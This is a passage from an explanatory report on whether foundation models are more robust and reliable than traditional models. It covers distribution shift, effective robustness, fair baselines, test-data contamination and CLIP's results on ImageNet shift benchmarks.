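# Are Foundation Models More Robust and Reliable than Traditional Models? How to Compare, Test and Safeguard Them

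## What is being compared, and what "robust" and "reliable" mean

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Developers train a traditional model for one task, on data they gathered for that task. By late 2026, the strongest foundation models can often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have settled some famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. But we can't tell from these abilities or from the number of users whether a bank should replace its loan-scoring model with a foundation model.

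### The two kinds of model

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a report from Stanford University, introduced the term "foundation model". The Stanford group chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and serves as a base that other people build on. Training on broad data usually means self-supervision, in which the training task comes from the data itself and needs no human labels. For example, BERT, an early language model, learned by guessing words that its developers had blanked out of sentences.

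For text, the standard example of a foundation model is GPT-3, a network with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). It learned to predict the next word, and it can sort film reviews, translate or write code. The traditional counterpart is something like a logistic regression that an analyst fits to a few thousand labelled reviews and that can only sort reviews. For images, the usual pair is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, and ResNet-50, a network trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet.

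Tables are the type of data that matters most to banks, insurers and hospitals. The traditional models for them are gradient-boosted trees, long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Analysts build a separate tree model for every dataset, as *TabAbax* (2026) notes. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) presents a foundation model that uses the labelled rows of a new table as context and predicts the unlabelled ones without retraining, for tables of up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. "Broad data" has an unusual meaning here, since the pretraining tables are largely synthetic. *TabICLv2* (2026) says that models of this type have overtaken boosted trees at the top of prediction benchmarks, though *TabAbax* still calls the trees highly competitive.

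The boundary between foundation and traditional models is blurry. A hospital's engineers might pretrain a modest image network on ImageNet and then fine-tune it to read chest X-rays. Like a foundation model, the network is pretrained, but on one labelled dataset, and it does only one job. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that engineers had worked this way for at least a decade, and that foundation models use no new technique, only much greater scale and breadth. Size alone doesn't separate the two kinds either. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 CLIP-type models, the smallest of which has only 63 million parameters. A workable convention is to classify models by their pretraining data, which makes the X-ray network a traditional model and a fine-tuned BERT a foundation model. Not everyone follows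 this convention, so anyone reading a comparison that depends on such a case should check what data the model was pretrained on.

### Four ways to put a foundation model to use

A traditional model is built for its task, but someone still has to decide how to apply a foundation model. Different choices can turn the same pretrained network into several rather different systems.

In zero-shot use, the model gets no training examples of the task at all. CLIP has an image encoder I and a text encoder T, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers in a shared space. To sort pictures of cars, the user writes a short description of each class c, such as "a photo of a truck", and CLIP assigns picture x to the class whose description points in the most similar direction:

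class(x) = the c that maximises cos(I(x), T(c))

Nobody has to label any cars, but Sarridis and colleagues point out that there is also no task-specific stage in which to correct a bias left over from pretraining.

Prompting means giving the model instructions in words, sometimes with solved examples. Researchers call the version with examples in-context learning, and TabPFN-2.5 does the same thing with labelled rows. Prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but the wording can affect its accuracy. Bommasani and colleagues cite work in which GPT-3's accuracy at judging film reviews depended on whether the prompt continued "Her sentiment towards the film was" or "My overall feeling was that the movie was".

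The other two methods involve training. For a linear probe, engineers freeze the pretrained network and train only a new last layer, a linear classifier that takes the network's internal representation of each input. In full fine-tuning, they start from the pretrained values and update all the parameters. This gives the task's data the most influence and brings the system closest to a traditional model. A robustness result for zero-shot CLIP may not hold for a fine-tuned CLIP, because their parameters differ.

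### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) divides it into the usual three types. For example, a lender might train its scoring model on loans from 2013, where x is what the lender knows about an applicant and y is whether the loan defaults.

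The inputs may change while their relationship to the outcome stays the same, which is called covariate shift. For example, if the lender starts advertising to self-employed people, the mix of applicants, p(x), changes, but the chance of default for any given applicant, p(y|x), does not. A perfect model of p(y|x) would still give the right probabilities, but a real model trained on few self-employed applicants may estimate their risk badly.

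In label shift, the label frequencies p(y) change, but the features of people within each label don't. For example, the lender might drop a final phone check that used to stop a random share of the people who would have defaulted. Defaults would become more common, but defaulters would look the same as before, and so would the people who repay.

The relation between x and y may also change, which is called concept shift. For example, if living costs rise, an income that covered the repayments in 2013 may no longer do so. The probability p(y|x) then changes in a way that depends on the applicant.

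Label shift has a tidy consequence. By Bayes' rule,

log odds of default given x = log [p(x|default) / p(x|repaid)] + log [p(default) / p(repaid)]

Under label shift, the first term on the right stays the same and the second changes by the same amount for every applicant. The model still ranks applicants as well as it did, but its probabilities are now wrong. Adding that amount to each applicant's predicted log-odds corrects them.

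Something close to this happened with real loans. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained three traditional models on 2013 loans from LendingClub, a US online lender, and applied them to loans from 2016. The default rate in the data rose from 15.6% for 2013 to 23.3% for 2016. If label shift were the only change, everyone's odds of default would have risen by a factor of about 1.64, and an applicant to whom a model gave a 10% chance of default would have had a chance of about 15%.

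The boosted trees ranked borrowers by risk about as well on the 2016 loans as on held-out 2013 loans. The chance that a random defaulter got a higher risk score than a random repayer was 0.652 for 2013 and 0.659 for 2016. A coin toss would give 0.5, so these models were weak even on the 2013 loans. The predicted probabilities became less accurate, with predicted and actual default rates differing by 7 to 8 percentage points on average across the three types of model. Adding a single constant cut the gap to between 0.5 and 3 points, but that constant came from the 2016 outcomes, which a lender in 2016 would not yet have had.

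This could be label shift, but a concept shift that raised everyone's odds equally would look the same. So might an artefact of the dataset, which keeps only loans whose outcome was already known when the records closed. Shoeibi and colleagues decline to name a cause. More generally, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) explains that measuring the three shifts exactly would require the true distributions, which nobody has for real data.

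Analysts can still narrow down the cause. Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, sets out a sequence of checks for a scoring model that separates good and bad borrowers less well than it used to. The analyst first rules out chance by resampling, then adjusts for changes in the mix of loan products, and then reweights the old applicants so that their features match those of the new ones. If the model's old performance, recomputed with those weights, drops to the current level, the change in inputs explains the decline. Any remaining gap is evidence that the relation between features and default has changed. Wang has tried the method only on simulated data, but the distinction matters financially because a lender can often fix a constant error in an afternoon and may need months to rebuild a model.

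A foundation model involves three datasets: the pretraining data, the 2013 loans used to adapt the model to the task, and the 2016 applicants. Broad pretraining could plausibly help with unfamiliar applicants, but it seems less likely to help with a concept shift, because the pretraining tables don't record how borrowers' living costs changed after 2013.

### Robust is one thing, reliable another

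In this report, robustness means that performance holds when conditions change. Reliability means correct, repeatable and predictable behaviour, with limited harm when something goes wrong. They are worth separating because a system can have either without the other. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, makes a similar distinction using international definitions: reliability is performance without failure over a set time "under given conditions", and robustness is performance across a variety of circumstances. The standard ISO/IEC 25059 instead treats robustness as part of reliability, as does *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which lists it beside consistency, predictability and safety.

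A loan-scoring model can be reliable without being robust. Boosted trees give the same application the same score each time. If their predicted default rates also match the actual rates for loans like those of 2013, the lender can use the predictions to set prices. Three years later, the same model may lead the lender to misprice its loans.

Agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, can be robust without being reliable. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models on customer-service and general-assistant tasks, making tools fail at random 20% of the time and changing data formats and field names. Most of the models coped well with both. The researchers then gave each agent the same task five times under the same conditions, with deliberate randomness switched off where the provider allowed it. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Some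 also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions, so calling an agent "robust" means little without specifying what it is robust to.

Greater capability does not guarantee reliability. In the same experiments, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and a limited system can be highly reliable on the tasks it can handle. How much unreliability matters depends on who, if anyone, checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable running unattended.

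Reliability claims need the same discipline. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that such a claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, stated operating conditions, and evidence. "The loan model is reliable" includes none of these. A claim that meets the standard is "For personal loans to salaried applicants, predicted default rates have stayed within two percentage points of actual rates in each of the last eight quarters." Because this claim is limited to salaried applicants, it is clear that someone must gather new evidence once the lender starts accepting self-employed applicants.

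### Spurious features and the Stanford claim

One cause of poor robustness is reliance on spurious features, which are cues that go with the right answer in the training data but do not cause it. In the textbook example, most photographs of cows include a pasture, so a network can score well by detecting grass but then miss a cow on a beach. Surgical markings in medical images have misled diagnostic models in the same way. Testing on more data like the training data won't expose the fault, because the spurious feature still predicts the right answer there.

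In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues made a two-sided claim about this. On the favourable side, they argued that pretraining on broad data improves accuracy under many kinds of shift at once, whereas most earlier remedies had worked only for narrow ones. Their main example compared CLIP with an ordinary ResNet-50. Both scored 76% on ImageNet, but CLIP led by 6 points on a newly collected version of the test and by 35 points on sketches of the same objects. Because the two models scored equally on ImageNet, ordinary accuracy can't explain CLIP's lead. Researchers call this kind of advantage effective robustness.

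But the report also warned that spurious features and changes over time would probably remain a problem. It said that broad pretraining may make the problem of spurious features better or worse, depending on the task and on what was in the pretraining data, and that larger models alone would not solve it. People sometimes overstate this warning as a rule that foundation models pick up spurious features at least as much as traditional models do.

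Later evidence mostly supports the careful version. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP resists spurious visual cues better than linear classifiers do, but does much worse with ambiguous words ("crane" the bird or the machine) and with text inside pictures. Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 models on pictures of cars pasted onto backgrounds that normally go with a different type of car, and scored each model on the group of pictures it handled worst. Model size had almost no correlation with that score. The training data mattered more. Models trained on one carefully filtered set of about two billion image-text pairs averaged 78.7%, against 54.1% for an unfiltered set of similar size. So a buyer who wants protection against spurious features learns more from how the developer filtered the data than from the model's size.

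The last part of the claim is that a foundation model's defects carry over to everything built on it. CLIP once labelled an apple as an iPod because somebody had stuck a paper sign reading "iPod" on it. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a face-recognition system built on CLIP's features would keep this sensitivity to text, even though recognising faces doesn't involve reading, and that a person might evade it by wearing clothes with words printed on them. Good properties can carry over too, so making the base model more robust may improve many products at once. A traditional model's defects generally affect only the one system that its builders trained.

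## Setting up a fair comparison

Suppose the lender wants to know whether a tabular foundation model would perform better than its boosted trees when the applicants change. It could run both on the 2016 loans and keep the winner, but the result would depend on choices made before the test: which traditional model to include, how much data and tuning to give each side, how to adapt the foundation model, and which shifted data to use. The foundation model may also have seen that data already.

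### The baseline, the data and the tuning

A foundation model can look good because it was compared with a weak baseline. In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) studied three fields with recently released foundation models: genomics, satellite imaging and time series. In each field, they developed, tuned and trained a traditional model using only data from the target task. These models were no more complicated than a lightly modified wide ResNet or a UNet, which are standard network designs, yet they matched or beat the latest foundation models in all three fields. This result may not carry over to everyday text and photographs, where large-scale pretraining had its first successes. Still, when a foundation model is reported to beat a baseline, readers should check how carefully that baseline was developed and tuned.

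For the lender, a good baseline is a set of boosted trees that an analyst has tuned recently. The scorecard that the bank has used since 2013 is also worth including, because beating it would show that the bank should upgrade. If the foundation model also beats the tuned trees, that shows the upgrade needs a foundation model.

Both models should then get the same labelled loans. The pretraining data should not be equalised, since that is what the lender would be buying. Tuning effort is harder to equalise because it takes different forms. Trying forty prompts and keeping the best counts as tuning, so an engineer who does this should run a comparable search over the trees' settings. Both searches should use held-out loans from the training period. If an engineer uses the 2016 results to choose either model's settings, that model's score on those loans no longer shows how it would have done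 on new applicants.

### The adaptation and the shift

CLIP's robustness depends on whether it has been fine-tuned. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) compared zero-shot CLIP models with the same models after fine-tuning on ImageNet, and with networks of the same design trained only on ImageNet. The zero-shot models were the most robust to five shifted versions of ImageNet. Fine-tuning reduced their advantage over the ImageNet-only networks but did not remove it. A hospital that plans to fine-tune should therefore test the fine-tuned model, because zero-shot results would overstate its robustness.

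Even the method used to turn a frozen model's features into predictions can affect how well a test on one data source guides the choice of model for another. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, tested 15 pretrained image encoders on white blood cells from four sources with different microscopes and preparation methods. They trained a linear probe for each encoder on one source and applied it to the others. An encoder's rank on the training source poorly predicted its rank on the other sources, with a median correlation of 0.45. When they instead gave each cell the label of the most similar training image, the correlation rose to 0.65.

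The shifted data should resemble the change that the buyer expects. Noise or blur added to existing images may be a poor substitute for real changes, though it is easy to add and needs no new labels. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 image models under 213 conditions. Robustness to artificial corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test. Robustness to deliberate attacks on the pixels had a correlation of −0.05 with robustness on ImageNetV2.

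Simulated changes in staining barely affected DinoBloom, a foundation model for blood cells, but it did badly on images from a different scanner. A hospital that expects to use a new scanner therefore needs test images from that scanner.

A fair comparison also needs more than one shift. Sharma and Tapadiva also trained a small ResNet-18 from scratch on the home images. It beat ten of the 15 pretrained encoders on one outside source and came last on the other two. Someone who tested only one of these sources could have concluded that traditional models hold up well or that they hold up badly, depending on the source.

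The test set also needs a realistic mix of cases. One common adjustment rescales a model's features using unlabelled images from the new site. It helped when the test set held equal numbers of each cell type. But real blood contains mostly neutrophils, and with a realistic mix it lowered the average score by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the lender, this means testing on later loans in the proportions that actually arrive, and reporting results separately for groups it expects to grow, such as the self-employed.

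### Test data in the pretraining data

The builder of a traditional model usually knows what is in the training set and can keep the test data out. When a foundation model is trained on hundreds of millions of web pages or pictures, the test data may be among them.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's CLIP, reports a search for duplicates of 35 test datasets in the pretraining data. Nine datasets had no detected overlap. The median overlap was 2.2%, and the largest was 21.5%. To see whether duplicates had raised the scores, OpenAI compared accuracy on overlapping and clean examples, but the two groups can differ in difficulty. On one video dataset, CLIP scored about 20 points lower on the overlapping examples, which does not suggest memorisation. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*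 (2024) criticises the comparison because of these possible differences in difficulty. It instead removes the overlapping images from the robustness tests and concludes that overlap had helped CLIP on natural shifts, though it calls this an initial attempt.

Duplicates of test images are only one way that training data can make a comparison unfair. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them from training images that are merely of the same general kind as the test images. In earlier work, Mayilvahanan's group had removed training images that closely resembled the test images, and CLIP still did well. This is a stronger check than removing images from the test, because it changes what the model learned, but many sketches, paintings and cartoons remained in the training set.

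To count artistic renditions, the group labelled thousands of pictures by hand and trained classifiers to tell renditions from natural images. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of LAION-200M, a deduplicated web dataset, and at least 0.4% of ImageNet, or about 16 million and 5,000 pictures respectively. A CLIP model trained on LAION is therefore exposed to far more renditions, such as sketches, than a network trained on ImageNet. CLIP models trained only on the natural images did noticeably worse on renditions.

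Whether this makes a comparison unfair depends on what the buyer wants to know. A shop that needs to sort customers' drawings can benefit from 16 million renditions in the pretraining data. But the result doesn't show that the model would do equally well on a kind of image missing from its pretraining, such as the output of a new medical scanner. Exact copies of test images in the pretraining data are never acceptable, because future customers won't send pictures whose answers the model has already seen.

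To measure the effect of exposure, Sharma and Tapadiva took an encoder with no blood-cell pretraining and fine-tuned it on labelled images from one scanner. They then trained a new classifier on the home images, as before. The score rose by 0.28 on the scanner used for fine-tuning and by 0.15 on one that was new to the encoder. The gain on the new scanner presumably came from learning about blood cells in general, which leaves about 0.13 for exposure to the scanner used for fine-tuning. However, fine-tuning with labels is a stronger form of exposure than ordinary pretraining. DinoBloom's pretraining data included all three of the outside sources, and its largest version still ranked only tenth of 15 on one of them.

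The simplest protection is to test on data that the developer could not have had, such as private records or cases from after pretraining ended. The lender can do this because its loan files were never on the web. Anyone testing on a public dataset needs the developer to disclose the pretraining data.

### Why raw shifted accuracy misleads

Even with all of this in order, comparing models only by their accuracy on shifted data can mislead. Taori and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores one point higher on the shifted test because it started higher, but it is less robust to the change, losing 14 points where the first loses only 5.

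Models that are more accurate on the standard test are nearly always more accurate on the shifted test too. If a foundation model leads on shifted data only because it is more accurate everywhere, a more accurate traditional model might bring the same benefit for less money. The size of the drop in accuracy between the two tests isn't enough to show which model is more robust either, because the expected drop depends on a model's accuracy on the standard test.

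Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model's shifted accuracy with what is normal for a model of its in-distribution accuracy. They call the difference effective robustness:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(in-distribution accuracy)

Here β is a prediction from a set of baseline models. In their study these were 78 networks that had trained on ImageNet alone, without any special robustness technique. They converted each accuracy x to the logit scale, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), which is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. They then fitted a straight line with slope w and intercept b through the baseline models:

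logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b

The logit scale stretches both ends of the range, so going from 98% to 99% is a larger change than going from 50% to 51%. Taori and colleagues chose it because it gave the best straight-line fits. On ImageNetV2, the line explained nearly all the variation among the baseline models.

Take an invented line with slope 1 and intercept −0.6, and a foundation model that scores 76% in distribution. Its odds of a correct answer are 0.76 / 0.24 = 3.17, and the logarithm of that is 1.153. Subtracting 0.6 gives 0.553. Converting back,

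β(0.76) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.553)) = 0.635

so a typical model at this level would score 63.5% on the shifted test. If the foundation model scores 70%, it has 6.5 points of effective robustness.

Suppose a rival model scores 90% in distribution and 80% on the shifted test. The line predicts 83.2% on the shifted test, so the rival's effective robustness is −3.2 points, even though it scores ten points higher than the foundation model on the shifted data. A buyer whose future cases look exactly like that shifted test should choose the rival. Effective robustness helps explain where a lead comes from, but a higher value doesn't make up for getting fewer cases right.

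Taori and colleagues found examples of this. On a test made of neighbouring video frames, networks trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the ResNet-50 versions among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than an ordinary ResNet-50. They call this second measure relative robustness, the change in a given model's shifted accuracy when a technique is applied, and recommend looking for gains on both measures. Few models had both. Training on far more data helped by about two points at best on ImageNetV2, and it did not always help. One network trained on 300 million images scored slightly below the line.

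An analyst comparing two models won't have 78 baseline models to fit a line, but can retrain the traditional model on a half, a quarter and an eighth of the data. When Taori and colleagues did this with ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change, so the weakened models stayed on the same line. Other kinds of data may behave differently. If the points don't fall near a line, the analyst should report the two accuracies without effective robustness.

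The same confusion arises with language models, because a model that is nearly always right will also be consistent across different versions of a prompt. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) therefore compares each model with a random baseline of the same accuracy. On average, the models were 43 points more robust than the baseline on film reviews and 63 points more robust on yes-or-no questions, so high accuracy alone did not explain their consistency.

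### Which data counts as in-distribution for CLIP?

The CLIP model that matched an ordinary ResNet on ImageNet beat it by 35 points on sketches, so its effective robustness is very high by the formula above. But ImageNet is in-distribution only for the ResNet, because CLIP learned from captioned pictures on the web. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) points out that the term "in-distribution" fits naturally only when a model has trained on data like the test data.

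*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the choice of in-distribution test matters. It compares models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned images, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the in-distribution test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when held-out YFCC pictures were used instead. Each group did relatively poorly on the test drawn from the other's training source, so the line predicted a low shifted score for it, and it then beat that prediction.

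Their solution is to use both home tests at once. The line becomes a plane, with x and y as a model's accuracies on the two tests:

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

Most of CLIP's apparent advantage then disappears. Average effective robustness over four shifted tests fell from 5.96 points to about zero for CLIP models that the team trained on 15 million LAION images, and from 2.59 to 0.77 for those trained on YFCC. Some of this drop was inevitable, because a second predictor always improves a fit and the plane was fitted partly to these same models. Larger LAION-trained models that the team downloaded and kept out of the fit provide better evidence. Their average fell from 22.59 points to 1.30, though 7.5 points remained on artistic renditions.

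CLIP's accuracy on sketches is unchanged, but it is roughly what one would predict from its accuracy on ImageNet and web pictures together. Crabbé and colleagues discuss this result but use only ImageNet as their starting point, and they find zero-shot CLIP clearly more robust. Both choices are defensible because they answer different questions. A company whose everyday pictures look like ImageNet, and which sometimes receives drawings, can rely on the comparison that starts from ImageNet alone. Someone who claims that CLIP's kind of pretraining gives a general resistance to change needs the comparison that starts from both ImageNet and web pictures, which gives that claim little support.

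The method requires knowing what every model trained on, which excludes most commercial models. OpenAI, for example, never released the training set for its original CLIP. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that their "shifted" tests may not be new to models trained on web data.

### Rankings can reverse

When many models score close to 100% on the ordinary test, their order there may say little about their order under shift. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark from October 2026, covers 17 robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. It has static shifts, which are in place before the robot starts, and runtime shifts, which occur while it is working, for example when an object moves halfway through the task. These are the average success rates of five of the policies, in percent:

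| Policy | Ordinary test | Static shifts | Runtime shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5 | 70.8 | 72.2 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 |

FastWAM beats π0.5 by 4.5 points on the ordinary test but loses to it under both kinds of shift. The benchmark's creators had used π0.5 to check every shifted task, which could have favoured it. But Cosmos Policy and MolmoAct2 also overtake FastWAM under shift, so the reversal doesn't depend on π0.5. Much of FastWAM's loss under static shift comes from changes to the camera or its images, where it succeeded 5% of the time and Cosmos Policy 71%. A factory with a fixed, well-protected camera might reasonably ignore that weakness.

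Results also depend on what changes and when. LingBot-VA succeeded 57% of the time when an object's target location was changed before the task began, but only 29% when the location moved during the task. Camera changes showed the opposite pattern, with 6% success when the change came before the task and 61% when it came during the task.

The benchmark has only eight evaluation tasks. It can show that the ordinary test is a poor way to choose among strong candidates, but it compares foundation models only with one another, so it can't show whether a traditional robot controller would have done better. The blood-cell comparison includes something closer to a traditional competitor, a general image network trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. DinoBloom's largest version ranked first of 15 encoders on the home images but tenth on images from the scanner mentioned earlier, where the general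 network ranked seventh.

### Signs of an unfair comparison

Readers can spot some faults in a published comparison without rerunning anything. A paper may name its traditional model but not report who tuned it or on what data. It may also report accuracy under distribution shift without in-distribution accuracy, so readers can't tell whether a model is more robust or just more accurate in general.

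A comparison can be unfair because some of the methods were trained on conditions close to those of the test. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) compares methods for making language models less sensitive to prompt wording. In one of its tests, some methods had been trained on most of the prompt templates used, while another had been trained on only one template per dataset. The paper acknowledges that the test was nearly in-distribution for the methods trained on many templates, and that this explains much of their advantage. It rightly relies mainly on a harder test with new tasks and new templates.

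The test set may also have been built from the errors of one of the models being compared. ImageNet-A consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that among models better than ResNet-50, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Beating a ResNet-50 on this dataset is therefore a much smaller achievement than it sounds.

An effective robustness figure is questionable when every model is nearly perfect in distribution. In the blood-cell comparison, all the pretrained encoders scored between 0.98 and 0.997 in distribution. Sharma and Tapadiva point out that a line fitted to points this close together means little, so they rely on the rankings instead.

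Shared settings can also be unfair if they suit only one side. Sharma and Tapadiva gave every encoder images 224 pixels wide, although DinoBloom's default is 518. At 518 pixels, DinoBloom's largest version rose from tenth place to the middle of the ranking but remained behind its smallest version. The researchers reported both results, so readers can see how much of the low ranking came from the image size.

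## Testing on new kinds of images

Most tests of how models handle unfamiliar pictures start from ImageNet, whose labelled photographs cover 1,000 classes such as bananas, payphones and rocking chairs. Researchers build a shifted test set by keeping the classes and changing the pictures. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) uses five popular such sets. The table describes them and gives the percentage accuracy of two models that OpenAI compared in 2021.

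| Test set | What it contains | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | The ordinary test photographs | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 25.2 | 60.2 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 of the classes | 37.7 | 88.9 |
| ObjectNet | Real objects at random angles, against random backgrounds | 32.6 | 72.3 |
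| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong | 2.7 | 77.1 |

In all five shifted sets, the pictures differ from ImageNet's for ordinary reasons, such as a camera angle or an artist's style. Other tests use artificial corruptions. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet's test photographs with noise, blur, weather effects or digital artefacts added at five levels of strength.

In these tests, an engineer trains a traditional network on ImageNet but gives a zero-shot model only the class names. Any tuning uses ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the shifted images are used only to score the finished model. The engineer then compares the model's accuracies on ordinary and shifted images with those of baseline models, usually by calculating effective robustness.

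Differences in labels can distort comparisons between test sets. ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, so its scores should be compared with scores on ordinary photographs of the same 200. Other test sets have labels that ImageNet lacks. If the correct label for a video frame is "person", testers have to accept an ImageNet network's guess of baseball player, bridegroom or scuba diver, whereas CLIP can use the word "person" directly. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that using each test's own class names raised CLIP's effective robustness by 5 points on average, with most of the gain on a few tests. A low score can therefore come partly from poorly matched labels.

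### The CLIP result of 2021

OpenAI chose the ResNet-101 for comparison because its ImageNet accuracy matched that of OpenAI's best zero-shot CLIP model. (The Stanford report from the same year describes the network as a ResNet-50.) CLIP led on every shifted set, with its smallest lead, 5.8 points, on ImageNetV2, the set most like ImageNet. On sketches, renditions and ObjectNet, CLIP got more than twice as many pictures right as the ResNet-101. The way researchers selected the images in ImageNet-A exaggerates CLIP's 74-point lead there. Across seven natural shifts, zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ordinary images and on shifted ones.

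This was a large advance, but OpenAI also reported limits. CLIP recognised only 88% of the handwritten digits in a standard dataset, while people recognise 99.75%. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *CLIP*, gives this as an example of poor generalisation to images not covered by its pretraining data. When OpenAI trained a classifier on CLIP's features using ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 percentage points, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* found that, except under natural shifts, CLIP was generally no more robust than standard ImageNet models.

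### Why was CLIP more robust?

CLIP differed from an ImageNet network in several ways, so the 2021 comparison could not show which difference mattered. Fang and colleagues tested five: the amount of training data, the kind of data, the captions used in training, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive objective. A contrastive objective trains a model to tell matching pairs, such as a picture and its caption, from mismatched ones.

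The amount of data was the easiest explanation to rule out, because Taori and colleagues had already found that training on less of the same data does not change effective robustness.

To isolate the effect of captions, the team recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, which already had class labels. They trained one network with the captions, as in CLIP, and another of the same design with the labels. The two were about equally robust, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's text encoder raised accuracy but did not increase effective robustness. Crabbé and colleagues also report that CLIP models trained on these captioned photographs typically lose more than half their accuracy under distribution shift.

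Fang and colleagues then kept the varied pictures but removed most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned pictures on which CLIP-style training does produce some robustness. They first trained a model on the pictures alone, then trained it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million pictures whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. The model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a full CLIP model, so replacing CLIP's language model with a simple word search through the captions lowered accuracy only slightly.

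The last two candidates, prompts and contrastive training, also explained little. Across more than a hundred combinations of prompts, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, as it would if random guesses replaced some of the model's answers. Contrastive training on ImageNet pictures without captions gave little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that the training data accounts for almost all of CLIP's advantage. On this view, captions help indirectly by letting developers use varied web pictures without paying people to label them.

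The conclusion may be slightly too strong, since many of the models in these experiments were weak. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) repeated its CLIP experiments with ordinary classifiers. More varied training images made both kinds of model more robust, but CLIP consistently did better, so captions or the training objective may also help.

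Still, recent models show that developers can do without captions. *DINOv3* (2025) presents an encoder with about 7 billion parameters, trained on images alone. The table compares it with its predecessor, DINOv2, and with SigLIP 2 and PEcore, two strong encoders trained on captioned images. Each has a linear probe trained on ImageNet, and the figures are accuracies in percent.

| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
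|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 79.5 | 65.4 | 81.1 | 66.4 | 81.7 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 71.3 | 91.1 | 79.0 | 86.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 81.6 | 71.8 | 92.2 | 78.6 | 84.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3 | 81.6 | 71.9 | 92.2 | 80.2 | 89.0 |

DINOv3 performs about as well as the two caption-trained encoders, and it had the lowest error of the four on ImageNet-C. The best three still score about 17 points lower on sketches than on ordinary photographs. The advantage also appears in object detection, which requires a model to locate objects as well as name them. A detector built on a frozen DINOv3 scored 66.4 on a test with six kinds of shift, while three other systems scored between 63.6 and 64.0. On ordinary pictures, all four systems scored within 1.5 points of one another.

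### Removing the sketches and paintings

Fang and colleagues showed that the training data mattered, but not which aspect of it helped. Varied photographs might give a model features that also work on drawings, or the model might need to train on the many drawings in the web data.

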